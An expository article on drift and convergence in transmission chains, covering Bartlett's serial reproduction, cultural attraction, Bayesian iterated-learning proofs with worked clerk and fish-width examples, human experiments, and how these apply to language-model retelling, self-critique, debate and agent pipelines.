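# Drift and convergence in language-model self-critique, debate and agent chains

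## What happens to content that is passed along a chain?

A transmission chain is a sequence of people or computer models in which each works from the previous one's output, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have studied such chains since the 1930s, and software developers now build them from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model may revise its own answer several times, several models may read one another's answers, or one model may write a report from another's notes. In human chains, the content tends to change until it resembles what the people in the chain already expected. If the same happens with language models, the final output could be plausible but false. This would matter to anyone who relies on that output, including those who hope to use some AI systems to supervise others.

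The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the first detailed study of how content changes along a chain of people in his 1932 book *Remembering*. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) describes the procedure. A participant studied a story, a joke or a picture and then reproduced it from memory. The next participant studied that reproduction instead of the original, and so on. Psychologists call this kind of transmission chain serial reproduction. In one chain, an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl became a cat over a series of redrawings. In another experiment, English-speaking participants passed on "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and lost many of its supernatural details or replaced them with elements familiar from English culture.

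Bartlett concluded that people rely on their cultural expectations when they reconstruct something from memory, and that the chain exaggerates this bias. This reading is persuasive, but his materials could not establish it. A folk tale has many features that can change, and the reproductions offer no separate measure of what participants expected beforehand. If the only evidence that they expected cats is that the owl turned into one, the explanation is circular. A cat may also simply be easier to draw than an owl, or one clumsy participant may have drawn something ambiguous that everyone afterwards copied carefully. Xu and Griffiths objected more mildly that such materials are rich in meaning but hard to control. They trained participants to expect certain widths of fish and then had them reproduce fish that varied only in width, which made Bartlett's claim testable.

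The statistical name for an expectation of this kind is a prior: the probabilities that a learner gives to the possibilities before seeing the present evidence. Someone who half remembers a small shape with pointed ears, and who has seen many cats and few hieroglyphs, does well to guess a cat. As Xu and Griffiths stress, a memory that combines prior knowledge with a noisy impression is biased, yet more accurate for it. The difficulty comes with repetition. Every member of the chain leans the same way, and no member can tell which parts of a drawing come from the original and which from a predecessor's guess. (Under idealised conditions there is a proof that, in the long run, the prior alone determines what the chain produces.)

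*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes two ways researchers have since used chains. Some use them to measure priors, for example in visual memory and musical rhythm, and others use them as small laboratory models of cultural change. Much of this work concerns iterated learning, a transmission chain in which each member infers a rule or belief from the previous member's output and uses it to produce new output. Similarly, children infer a grammar from their parents' sentences and later speak to their own children.

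### Drift and attractors

Drift is change that accumulates over the steps of a chain, whether in a constant direction or at random. In *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, Kashima (2014) uses the word only for random processes. The wider sense suits language models better, because five retellings of a text are usually too few to tell whether the change is random or directional.

An attractor is content or behaviour towards which a chain moves from many different starting points. The idea comes from cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber set out in the 1990s. The theory tries to explain why tales, recipes and children's games can last for generations although people often copy badly. Sperber's answer is that people largely reconstruct what they hear, and do so in similar ways. Some variants are therefore "more likely to be the outcome of transformations than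 others" (Buskell, 2017, *What are cultural attractors?*). Sperber insisted that an attractor is a statistical description of where changes tend to lead, not their cause, and that the causes have to be found case by case.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that when a child learns the word "red", their idea of a typical red moves towards a region of red that human colour vision makes stand out. The child does not simply adopt the first sample or average all of them. Because other people's colour vision works in much the same way, the word's meaning stays stable as people pass it on. Words like "crimson" and "indigo" lack this support, and speakers' interpretations of them vary more.

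Loanwords are another case. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Culture without copying or selection* that when Hawaiian speakers adopt English words, they turn *b* and *f* into *p*, *r* into *l*, and several other consonants, including *t*, *d* and *s*, into *k*, so "tin", "din" and "sin" would all start with the same sound. They also simulated the general process with points scattered over a square. At each step a new set of points replaced the old, each displaced from some point in the previous set. In one version the displacement could go in any direction, like a copying error. In the other it went mostly towards the centre, by anything from zero to twice the earlier point's distance from the centre, so points further out tended to move further. This second kind of change was enough to keep the population stable, without accurate copying or any preference for points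 near the centre as models. The researchers chose the centre themselves, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can work but not where the attractors of any real chain lie.

Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, imagines a photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than its original. If someone keeps feeding the copies back in, the page eventually turns black, and from then on each copy matches its original perfectly. Someone who saw only these later copies could reasonably conclude that the photocopier works. Morin is arguing against the belief that traditions last because humans are gifted imitators, but the argument applies to any chain. Once the content has stopped changing, its stability is no evidence that the earlier steps preserved anything. Morin does not count random distortions as attraction, because a photocopier that left a smudge in a different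 place each time would ruin the page without moving it toward any particular result.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) applied Bartlett's design and Sperber's theory to language models. They define an attractor as the value at which some property of the text, such as its positivity, would settle if the rewriting continued. Unlike a prior, which belongs to a learner, an attractor belongs to the whole process, including the instructions. The researchers chose this definition partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors in the sense that people do.

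### Four loops built from language models

In a retelling loop, a model receives a text and an instruction, such as to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. A fresh copy of the model then receives the result with the same instruction. Each copy after the first receives only the latest version, not the original. Perez and colleagues ran such chains for fifty steps. In an everyday version, one website would have a chatbot reword a news story, a second would have its own chatbot reword the first site's version, and so on. This setup is the closest to Bartlett's experiments, but the model has the text in front of it while it writes, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the changes.

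A self-critique loop needs only one model. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it in response, for up to four rounds. Much more passes from step to step than in a retelling. When the model criticises, it receives the original request and the current draft. When it revises, it receives the request and all the earlier drafts and criticisms. But the same model performs every step, and unless someone adds a document or a test result, no new information about the world enters after the first draft.

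In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question separately, then each reads the others' answers and answers again. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) mostly used three copies of one model and two rounds, but they illustrated the procedure with two copies and a school maths problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy put the total at 225 gems and the other at 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later it agreed with the other on 595, the correct total (175 + 140 + 280). The models exchange their answers and reasoning, and all of them can still see the question. Judged debate, in which opponents argue before a judge, is a different procedure.

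An agent pipeline divides a job among models with different tasks. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built one for questions about company finances. A "researcher" extracts figures from official filings, an "analyst" calculates changes and ratios, a "writer" turns these into prose and a "reviewer" checks the prose. Each model after the researcher receives only the previous model's text, so it cannot check the figures against the filings. The paper illustrates the danger with a false figure of $71.2 billion for Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was actually $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3 per cent from the false figure, and the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer can check only whether the text is consistent with itself, and approves it.

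How far findings from human chains apply to language models depends on what is passed along and whether each step repeats the same task. In serial reproduction, each person sees only the previous person's version, and retelling loops work the same way. Self-critique and debate differ because earlier material stays in the model's context. A pipeline also passes on only the previous stage's output, but each stage performs a different task, so there is no repeated step whose effects could stabilize. Errors can still accumulate along the way.

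Keeping the question in view helps more with some tasks than with others. The problem about the gems contains everything needed for the answer, so a model that rereads it can redo the arithmetic. Du and colleagues also asked for short biographies of computer scientists. Those questions give little more than a name, so a model that rereads one will find no dates or institutions to check a claim against.

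### Direction, endpoint and truth

Saying that a chain "drifts" or "converges" can mean any of three things: that the content changes in a consistent direction, that it ends up the same from different starts, or that the content it ends with is false. Buskell finds that the literature on culture already confuses direction with endpoint, using "attractor" in four senses: a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that becomes more common, and an equilibrium at which the variants settle. A pattern need not produce a cluster, for instance if people's reconstructions jump from one variant to a very different one. Similarly, if every reteller cuts a tenth of the words, all stories get shorter, but a story about a wedding and a story about a fire remain different for many retellings.

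An experimenter has to start a chain from several points to find out whether it has an attractor. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) used ten texts that ranged from heavily hedged to highly assertive. After a hundred AI retellings, all ten scored near 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, because the cautious texts had become bolder and the bold ones more cautious. Someone who tested only bold texts would have concluded that AI retelling makes prose more cautious and missed the shift in the other direction.

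The way content changes along a chain does not show whether the endpoint is true or false. Claidière and colleagues mention a student taking lecture notes who correctly writes a word that the lecturer has misspelt on the board. Suppose that a chain of such students copy one another's notes. Whether the lecturer wrote "recieve" or "receeve", the notes will soon read "receive" and stay that way. The change has a consistent direction and reaches the same end from different starts, and the result is right even though the copy is unfaithful. Now suppose that the lecturer mentions a historian called Jon Smyth. The same students may well change the name to John Smith, and they would do the same with "Jon Smith" or "John Smyth". The direction and endpoint look just as they did before, but the notes now give the wrong name. Telling the two cases apart requires an external check, meaning evidence from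 outside the chain, such as the title page of one of the historian's books.

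## Why would a chain converge on what its members already expect?

A chain can lose the information it started with even if every member reasons correctly. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that under certain conditions the long-run outcome depends only on the prior that the members share, not on what the first member received or how much information each member passes on. They were asking whether features common to all human languages could arise simply because each generation learns from the last, but their proof covers anything that passes from learner to learner.

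### How one member reasons

Suppose a historian's surname is Smyth, and a series of clerks copies it from one register into the next. Each clerk reads a single handwritten entry, decides whether the previous clerk meant Smith or Smyth, and writes an entry for the next clerk. Because of slips of the pen and unclear handwriting, the next clerk reads the intended name 90 per cent of the time and the other name 10 per cent. Smith is the more common name, so before reading the entry, every clerk gives Smith a probability of 0.8 and Smyth 0.2.

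Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such a prior with evidence:

p(h|d) = p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here h is a hypothesis (the previous clerk meant Smyth), d is the data (the entry looks like "Smyth"), p(h) is the prior, p(d|h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and p(h|d) is the posterior. Dividing by p(d), the overall probability of the data, makes the posteriors for all the hypotheses add up to one.

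*Model 16*, an online tutorial on iterated learning, illustrates the rule with a headache. Someone who often has indigestion gives it a prior of 0.5, against 0.4 for dehydration and 0.1 for a brain tumour. Dehydration causes a headache with probability 0.9, a tumour with 0.8 and indigestion with only 0.1. Given the headache, the probabilities are about 0.74 for dehydration, 0.16 for a tumour and 0.10 for indigestion. A tumour would explain the headache almost as well as dehydration, but it remains unlikely because its prior was low.

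The clerks are in a similar position. For a clerk who reads "Smith", the two products are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for Smith and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for Smyth, so the posterior for Smith is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. For a clerk who reads "Smyth", they are 0.08 for Smith and 0.18 for Smyth, so the posterior for Smyth is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The second clerk has read the right name but still sees a 31 per cent chance that it was a slip for Smith.

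The clerk now has to settle on one name. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners sample from the posterior, which means they choose each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior probability. Of a hundred clerks who read "Smyth", about 69 would keep it and 31 would change it to Smith. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people match their choices to probabilities in this way, even though always choosing the likelier option would be right more often.

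### From one clerk to a long chain

The name a clerk settles on depends on the previous clerk's choice but not on any earlier one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a Markov chain. With two names, two probabilities describe it completely. Let q₁₂ be the probability that a clerk settles on Smith when the previous clerk settled on Smyth, and q₂₁ the probability of the opposite change.

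Smyth can turn into Smith in two ways. The next clerk may misread the entry (probability 0.1) and believe the misreading (0.973), or read it correctly (0.9) and assume it is a mistake (0.308). The total probability is q₁₂ = 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374. The probability that Smith turns into Smyth is q₂₁ = 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692 = 0.094. A Smyth entry is therefore about four times as likely to become Smith as a Smith entry is to become Smyth.

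Now let p be the probability that a clerk has settled on Smith. For the next clerk this probability is p(1 − q₂₁) + (1 − p)q₁₂. It stops changing when the losses equal the gains, so that p × q₂₁ = (1 − p) × q₁₂. Solving for p gives the limit:

p = q₁₂ / (q₁₂ + q₂₁)

For the clerks this is 0.374/0.468, or 0.8, which is exactly the prior probability of Smith.

Each step multiplies the distance from the limit by the same factor, 1 − q₁₂ − q₂₁, here about 0.53. The historian's name is Smyth, so the chain starts with that name with probability 1. The first clerk settles on it with probability 0.63, the second with 0.43, the fifth with 0.23 and the tenth with 0.20. By then the chance of finding Smyth in the register is almost the same as if the historian's name had been Smith.

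The name in a chain keeps switching, even after reaching Smith, and over a long period it is Smith about four-fifths of the time. The stationary distribution, the spread of outcomes the chain settles into, gives the chance of finding each name at a given moment. Finding Smyth in a late register would not show that the original had survived, because clerks also produce that name by accident.

### Why the limit equals the prior

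The two rates produce exactly 0.8 because, although many chains change names, the changes in each direction cancel out. Suppose that in a thousand such chains, 800 clerks have settled on Smith and 200 on Smyth, as in the prior. The 800 produce 720 entries that look like "Smith" and 80 that look like "Smyth". The 200 produce 20 and 180. The next clerks therefore face 740 entries that read "Smith", and their posterior for Smith is 720/740, so 720 of them choose Smith and 20 choose Smyth. Of the 260 who read "Smyth", 80 choose Smith and 180 choose Smyth. The totals are again 800 and 200.

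The general proof is the same calculation in symbols. If the learners at one step hold hypotheses in proportion to the prior, each possible set of data d turns up with probability p(d). The probability that the next learner chooses hypothesis h is then the sum of p(h|d) × p(d) over all d. By Bayes' rule, each term in that sum equals p(d|h) × p(h). For any given h, the probabilities p(d|h) add up to one over all d, so the sum is p(h), and the hypotheses still follow the prior at the next step and every step after it.

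Griffiths and Kalish also explain the result less formally. The historian's real name enters the chain once, as a single piece of evidence, but every clerk applies the prior again.

Statisticians had long used the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw several quantities from a joint distribution too complicated to draw from directly. A computer draws one quantity given the current values of the others, then the next given the updated values, and so on in rotation. After enough rounds the draws follow the joint distribution, whatever the starting values. Iterated learning does this with two quantities, the hypothesis and the data. Each learner draws a hypothesis given the data it receives, then uses that hypothesis to draw new data for the next learner. The chain is therefore a Gibbs sampler for the joint distribution p(d|h) × p(h), and existing theorems about Gibbs samplers apply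 to it. One is that the distance from the limit shrinks geometrically, as it does for the clerks.

The data that the learners produce also converge, to the distribution produced by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then drawing data from that hypothesis. In the long run, 74 per cent of the entries will look like "Smith", slightly less than the 80 per cent of clerks who mean "Smith".

Giving each clerk more evidence slows the convergence but doesn't change its limit. If every clerk wrote the name three times for the next one to compare, the fifth clerk would settle on Smyth with probability 0.59 instead of 0.23, but that probability would still approach 0.2 as the chain grew longer.

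### What the proof assumes

All the members must have the same prior and produce data in the same way. Each must learn only from the data the previous member produced, so a clerk who looked at the title page of one of the historian's books would violate this condition. Griffiths and Kalish show that a very large population can replace the single line of learners if everyone learns from a randomly chosen member. The share of the population that ends up with each hypothesis then matches that hypothesis's prior probability.

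Less obviously, convergence on the prior also requires the learners to know how reliable their data are. If the clerks believed entries were right 99 per cent of the time when the true figure was 90, they would accept most misreadings in both directions, and the long-run share of Smith would fall from 0.8 to about 0.58. The prior would still affect the output, but one could no longer infer it directly from that share.

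The chain must also be ergodic. For a finite set of hypotheses, this means that learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other, and that the chain does not run through them in a fixed cycle. If clerks never misread an entry, neither Smith nor Smyth would ever change, so the last spelling would always match the first. A little noise removes this dependence on the starting point, though with very little noise it may take a long time.

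In this theory, a learner's "prior" includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for them to adopt, such as experience in other areas and the limits of working memory. Griffiths and Kalish advise against reading it as innate knowledge, or even as a conscious belief. The theory applies even if people don't calculate with Bayes' rule, as long as their behaviour comes close to what the rule would produce.

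Chains may converge even when their learners are not Bayesian. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work that found similar dynamics in learners trained by gradient-based optimization, the general method by which neural networks learn. Its explanation is that any imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough. That is plausible for convergence itself, since every finite ergodic Markov chain has a single stationary distribution, whether or not its members follow Bayes' rule. But the Bayesian assumptions are what make this distribution match the prior. Without them, a chain may reliably settle on something that none of its members expected. Researchers who use chains to measure the priors of people or language models depend on that match, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains* (2025) lists a shared posterior among its assumptions.

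### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

Instead of sampling from the posterior, a learner could always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability (maximum a posteriori estimation). A clerk who works this way and reads "Smyth" will always keep it, because its posterior probability of 0.69 is more than a half. The clerk will also always keep "Smith", so the prior never changes a decision. A name changes only when someone misreads an entry, which happens 10 per cent of the time in either direction, so the formula gives a limit of 50/50.

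Now let the clerks read the intended name only 75 per cent of the time. For a clerk who reads "Smyth", the products are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for Smith and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for Smyth. Smith is now the likelier name whatever the entry looks like, so the first clerk writes Smith and so does everyone after. Under sampling, the same increase in noise speeds up convergence but leaves the limit at 0.8 for Smith. Under either rule, a chain that starts from Smyth gives that name these probabilities:

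| How clerks decide | Entries read correctly | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 90% | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sampling | 75% | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Most probable name | 90% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Most probable name | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The even split depends on every entry being informative. Suppose that half of the entries have an ink blot over the vowel, making the two names indistinguishable, and that clerks read the rest correctly 90 per cent of the time. A clerk who always picks the likelier name will write Smith whenever there is a blot. The chance of changing the other name to Smith is then 0.55, the chance of the reverse is 0.05, and Smith's long-run share is about 92 per cent. This share is the same for any prior on Smith between 0.5 and 0.9, so a clerk who thinks Smith only slightly more common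 has the same effect as one who is fairly sure of it.

This affects what we can infer about the members' beliefs from a chain's output. An outcome that appears 92 per cent of the time indicates a strong expectation if the members sample, but may reflect a very weak one if they pick the most probable hypothesis. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a grammatical feature found in nearly every language need not come from a strong constraint in the human mind, because cultural transmission can amplify a weak bias.

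Griffiths and Kalish found the same contrast in a simulation with 260 possible languages. In four of them, each part of a word stood for a part of its meaning. The other 256 paired words with meanings arbitrarily. When learners sampled a language, the four systematic languages appeared roughly in proportion to their prior probability, however many examples each learner saw. When learners picked the most probable language and the systematic ones had half of the total prior probability, a single example per step eliminated the arbitrary languages. With ten examples, some of them came back for short periods. The amount of information passed on therefore affects only the speed of change when learners sample, but it can affect the endpoint when they pick the most probable language.

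It is unclear which rule describes people better. Griffiths and Kalish favor sampling because of experiments on probability matching, but they note that few studies had examined the question in language learning.

### Chains that pass on a quantity

Many things that people pass on vary by degree, such as a length, a price or the confidence of a claim. Xu and Griffiths worked out this case for a remembered width. Suppose that people expect widths to follow a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² (variance is a measure of spread), and that perception adds noise with variance σₓ². The best reconstruction is then a compromise between what someone saw and what they expected, and the chain follows a simple equation:

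xₙ₊₁ = (1 − λ)μ₀ + λxₙ + noise, where λ = 1/(1 + σₓ²/σ₀²)

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, because each value is a linear function of the previous one plus noise. The weight people give to what they saw is λ, a number between 0 and 1. When their perception is sharp compared with the range of widths they expect, λ is close to 1 and the chain converges slowly. Poorer perception or narrower expectations lower λ and speed up convergence.

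When the noise in perception has a quarter of the prior's variance, λ is 0.8, so each person keeps on average 80 per cent of the deviation from the expected width. A fish that starts 1 cm wider than expected is on average 0.8 cm too wide after one reproduction, about 0.5 cm after three and about 0.11 cm (0.8¹⁰) after ten. Ten reproductions therefore remove almost nine-tenths of the original deviation, even though each one looks fairly faithful.

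Whether people sample or choose the most probable value matters much less in this model. The peak of a bell curve is also its mean, so both kinds of chain centre on μ₀ and approach it at the same rate, differing only in their spread around it. With λ at 0.8 and a prior whose standard deviation is 1 cm, the standard deviation of the widths settles at about 1.1 cm if people sample both when storing a width and when reproducing it. It settles at about 0.8 cm if they store the most probable value and only the reproduction is noisy. If there were no randomness at either stage, the chain would move steadily to the mean and stop there. Xu and Griffiths thought this unlikely for people.

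### Tests with people

For a fair test, researchers must know the prior before the chain begins, which Bartlett's stories and drawings did not allow. One solution is a task for which earlier experiments have revealed people's expectations. In function learning, participants see pairs of magnitudes, such as the length of one bar and the height of another, and work out how the two are related. People learn the relationship most easily when the second magnitude rises in a straight line with the first, and their early guesses tend to follow that pattern.

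In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky used this task with 288 students, arranged in 32 transmission chains of nine. The first person in each chain learned 50 pairs that followed a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or no pattern. They then predicted the second magnitude without feedback, and their predictions were taught to the next person, who did not know where they came from. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended in a rising straight line, and even random points usually turned into one within a few steps. *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information* (Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish, 2013) cites the 28-of-32 result as its starting point.

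Three of the other four chains ended on a falling line, and one had not settled. This could be because people give falling lines a small prior probability, or because some chains needed more time. Nine steps are too few to tell these explanations apart. The experiment shows strong movement towards a known expectation, but it does not establish that the proportions of final outcomes match a prior.

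In the 2013 study, Griffiths and colleagues tested the prediction about speed. Every chain began with a falling line and ended when the responses had flipped to a rising one, or after eleven people. When each person learned from only four observations, all five chains flipped, after one, three, five, six and ten generations. When each person learned from forty different observations, only two of five chains flipped, and the other three still followed the falling line after eleven generations. Two of five also flipped when each person saw four observations ten times each. Repeating the same few points preserved the falling line about as well as showing new ones. In theory, new points should have helped somewhat more, but a small difference would have been hard to detect with five chains per condition.

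Xu and Griffiths took a more direct approach by training the prior themselves. Students learned to tell "fish-farm" fish, whose widths clustered around a mean, from "ocean" fish of all widths. The mean was 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Students then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish until it seemed equally wide. The 18 students in each group formed 120 parallel chains, with each student reproducing all 120 widths left by the previous one. Both groups started from the same widths, spread evenly from 2.63 to 5.75 cm.

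The first students' reproductions averaged 4.22 and 4.21 cm in the two sets of chains. By the eighteenth student the averages were 3.20 and 3.68 cm, a separation in the direction of the training. As the equation predicts, the students made wide fish narrower and narrow fish wider, and the size of these errors implies a λ of about 0.66. At that rate less than a thousandth of the starting deviation would remain after 18 steps, so the chains had time to settle.

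The chains did not settle at the trained means, however. Both groups' averages were too low, and they differed by only about half a centimetre, although the trained means were more than a centimetre apart. Xu and Griffiths suspected that students already had ideas about the width of fish. To check this, they ran chains without any training, in which each student unknowingly reproduced their own earlier responses. These chains settled at an average of 3.54 cm. Almost all those that began with the narrowest fish moved towards wider ones, so a tendency to make every fish narrower could not by itself explain the low endpoint.

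A mixture of old and new expectations can explain why the second group ended below 4.72 cm. It cannot fully explain why the first group ended at 3.20 cm, which is below both the trained and untrained means. A small additional tendency to make fish too narrow might account for the rest, because a chain magnifies such errors. If everyone sets the width too low by the same amount, the endpoint falls by that amount divided by 1 − λ, which is about three times the individual error when λ is 0.66.

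Another of their experiments shows how easy it is to miss a bias in single reproductions. Students again trained on one of the two means, then worked on chains of their own responses, mixed with ordinary trials in which the fish came from the training distribution. On the ordinary trials their reproductions averaged 3.63 and 4.53 cm, close to what they had learned, but the chains settled lower, at 3.32 and 4.01 cm.

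The theory also predicts the shape of the final distribution, and a final experiment tested this using a prior with two peaks. Students learned that red fish were usually about 3.66 cm wide and blue fish about 4.72 cm. They then reproduced the widths of fish shown either in colour or in grey. When the fish were in colour, the widths formed two clusters for 34 of 35 students. When the fish were grey, two clusters fitted the results significantly better than one for 18 of the 34 students whom the researchers could analyse. Chains can therefore preserve more than an average, although for many of the students who saw grey fish, any second peak was too small to detect in the last twenty reproductions of each chain.

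## What keeps a chain from sliding back to its members' expectations?

The proof that a chain settles on its members' prior assumes a closed line of identical learners. Real chains often violate these conditions. Some violations let a chain keep or improve on what it started with, while others lead to an outcome that no member expected.

### Evidence from the world

People use language to talk about things they can see. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, learners see events together with the words for them, but the events alone give no hint about which language is in use. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped this assumption. Suppose that one possible language has words for large and small objects, and another has words for dark and light ones. A learner who notices that objects come in two distinct sizes may favour the first language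 before hearing a single word. The probability of a language h given the events x, written p(h|x), then differs from the prior p(h), and the chain settles approximately on

π(h) = Σₓ p(h|x) × Q(x)

where Q(x) is the probability that the world produces the events x. A language's long-run share now depends both on the prior and on how well the language fits the world. If learners see no events, the formula gives the prior again. The result is approximate because it assumes that every learner sees a representative sample of events.

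Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares of different sizes and shades. In one version, the sizes fell into two groups with a gap between them. In another, the shades did, and in a third, both varied evenly. The first person in each chain learned a random three-letter word for every square. After 20 people, only a few words remained in the first two versions, and they mostly divided the squares at the gap. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 a perfect match, languages for squares with a gap in size scored 0.70 for agreement with a division by size and 0.08 for one by shade. With a gap in shade, they scored 0.07 for size and 0.70 for shade. Without a gap, both scores were close to zero. Each version had only two chains, though the two agreed every time. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014).

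In this experiment, the squares came from outside the chain but the words for them did not, so no word could be wrong. When there is a correct answer, new evidence may help less than expected.

### What each member passes on

Suppose that each clerk copying the historian's name also asks a different acquaintance of the historian, who gives the right name, Smyth, 90 per cent of the time. A clerk now assigns Smyth a probability of 0.95 if the register and the acquaintance both give Smyth, 0.20 if they disagree and 0.003 if both give Smith. By the same calculation as before, the long-run share for Smyth is 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the acquaintances.

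This is much better than 20 per cent, but a clerk who ignored the register and relied only on an acquaintance would choose Smyth 63 per cent of the time. Even after a thousand clerks have each asked a different acquaintance, consulting the register makes the next clerk slightly less accurate. An entry gives a name but not the strength of the evidence for it, and the next clerk treats it as though its writer had known the answer.

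Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, compared two things that learners could pass on when they also received fresh evidence. The "ratchet" means that each generation builds on the knowledge of the last. The task was again to learn how two quantities are related. As Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) explain in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, some participants received the previous person's examples mixed with real observations and could not tell them apart. These chains did no better than individuals who had only the real observations. When participants instead passed on their whole theory of the relationship, the chains eventually reached the correct theory.

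In the mathematical version, one learner's posterior becomes the next learner's prior, so the last learner reaches the same posterior as someone who has seen all the evidence. The odds for Smyth start at one to four. If the clerks recorded odds instead of a name, each correct acquaintance would multiply those odds by nine and each mistaken one would divide them by nine. After ten clerks, nine of whom had asked a correct acquaintance, the odds would be 9⁸/4 to one, or more than ten million to one.

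People usually pass on only part of what they know, such as a conclusion without its supporting evidence. Whalen and colleagues tested this case with 927 people in 45 chains. Each participant had to identify which four of eight blocks were "blickets". They saw two, four or six of the blocks tested on a machine that lit up 90 per cent of the time for a blicket and 10 per cent for any other block, and they saw how the previous person had sorted all eight. Accuracy improved over the first few people, but the gains were limited in most conditions. Their size depended on how hard the rule for identifying blickets was and how many blocks each person saw tested.

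A bare conclusion can therefore carry some knowledge forward, which weakens Beppu's claim that observing other people's behaviour is not enough for knowledge to accumulate. Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, had already objected that if accumulation required people to communicate their beliefs, nobody could explain how humans acquired that ability. This is a good argument that communicating beliefs is not strictly necessary, but Bryson agrees that it speeds accumulation up, and in a chain of five or ten steps speed may matter more than strict necessity.

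### Feedback on success

Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, tested with 1,250 participants whether people can overcome their biases by trying out ideas and keeping the ones that work. In the main task, each person saw the previous person's virtual arrowhead for three seconds and rebuilt it from memory by adjusting its width and length. They then tested four variations, saw how many calories each would earn on a hunt, and chose a final design for a bonus payment. The next person in the chain inherited that design. The researchers ran 25 chains of ten people in each of four environments, which differed only in which arrowhead was best.

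Another 250 people simply reproduced arrowheads from memory, without any scores. The average of their designs served as an estimate of what people expect an arrowhead to look like. Call this expected design μ and the best design θ*. Suppose that rebuilding from memory closes a fraction k of the gap between the current design and μ, and that practice closes a fraction g of the gap between the current design and θ*. (In the fish experiments, k was 1 − λ.) The average design stops changing when the two pulls balance:

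θ = μ + β(θ* − μ), where β = g/(g + k)

The designs ended up about a third of the way from the expected arrowhead to the best one, so by this formula expectations pulled about twice as strongly as the scores. Out of a possible 1,000 calories, participants averaged 950 where the best arrowhead was closest to the expected one and 856 where it was furthest away. The researchers found no significant further improvement after the third person.

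Feedback helped in every environment, since these designs scored higher than those of the people who only reproduced arrowheads. The small number of practice shots doesn't explain the shortfall. When Thompson and Griffiths simulated unbiased people who tried four random variations and passed on the best, the chains approached the best design in all four environments. The shortfall came from rebuilding the design from memory. If participants had received an exact blueprint, k would have been zero and, according to the formula, even weak feedback would eventually have led to the best arrowhead.

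### Longer lessons

A chain can also hold on to its starting content without any new evidence if each member passes on more data than the last. Having every clerk write the name three times only delays the slide towards the prior, because each clerk still has the same small chance of changing the name and a long enough chain will contain one who does. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that a slowly growing number of examples solves this problem. The chance of a change then falls so quickly from one learner to the next that all the chances together stay below any limit one chooses. A sufficient number of examples for learner t is

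mₜ = (4/d²) × ln(nt/(εp))

where n is the number of hypotheses, p the prior probability of the original one and ε the acceptable risk of losing it. The distance d measures how different the data from the original hypothesis look from those of its closest rival, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

For the clerks, d² is 0.64. To keep Smyth with a probability of at least 90 per cent at every point in an endless chain, the first clerk needs about 29 copies of the name, the tenth 43, the hundredth 58 and the millionth 115. Each time the number of clerks grows tenfold, the last one needs about 14 more copies.

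For quantities that vary by degree, Chazelle and Wang's guarantee requires more examples, with the number growing slightly faster than the learner's position in the chain. The fish equation shows why. If each person could look at m independent copies, the share of the original deviation lost at each step would be roughly proportional to 1/m. Some of the deviation survives forever only if the sum of these losses is finite. If m grew only in proportion to position, the losses would add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Letting learners choose their teachers at random brings the requirement back to roughly the logarithm of their position.

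Longer lessons preserve a false starting point just as well as a true one. If the first entry in the register had given the wrong name, the extra copies would have kept the mistake.

### Several teachers

Griffiths and Kalish's result for large populations required each person to learn from only one other. Kenny Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated learners who hear several speakers. Everyone in his model uses one of two grammars, A or B. Learners give A a prior probability of 0.6, and speakers produce 5 per cent of their sentences from the other grammar by mistake. Each learner hears three sentences and then samples a grammar from the posterior.

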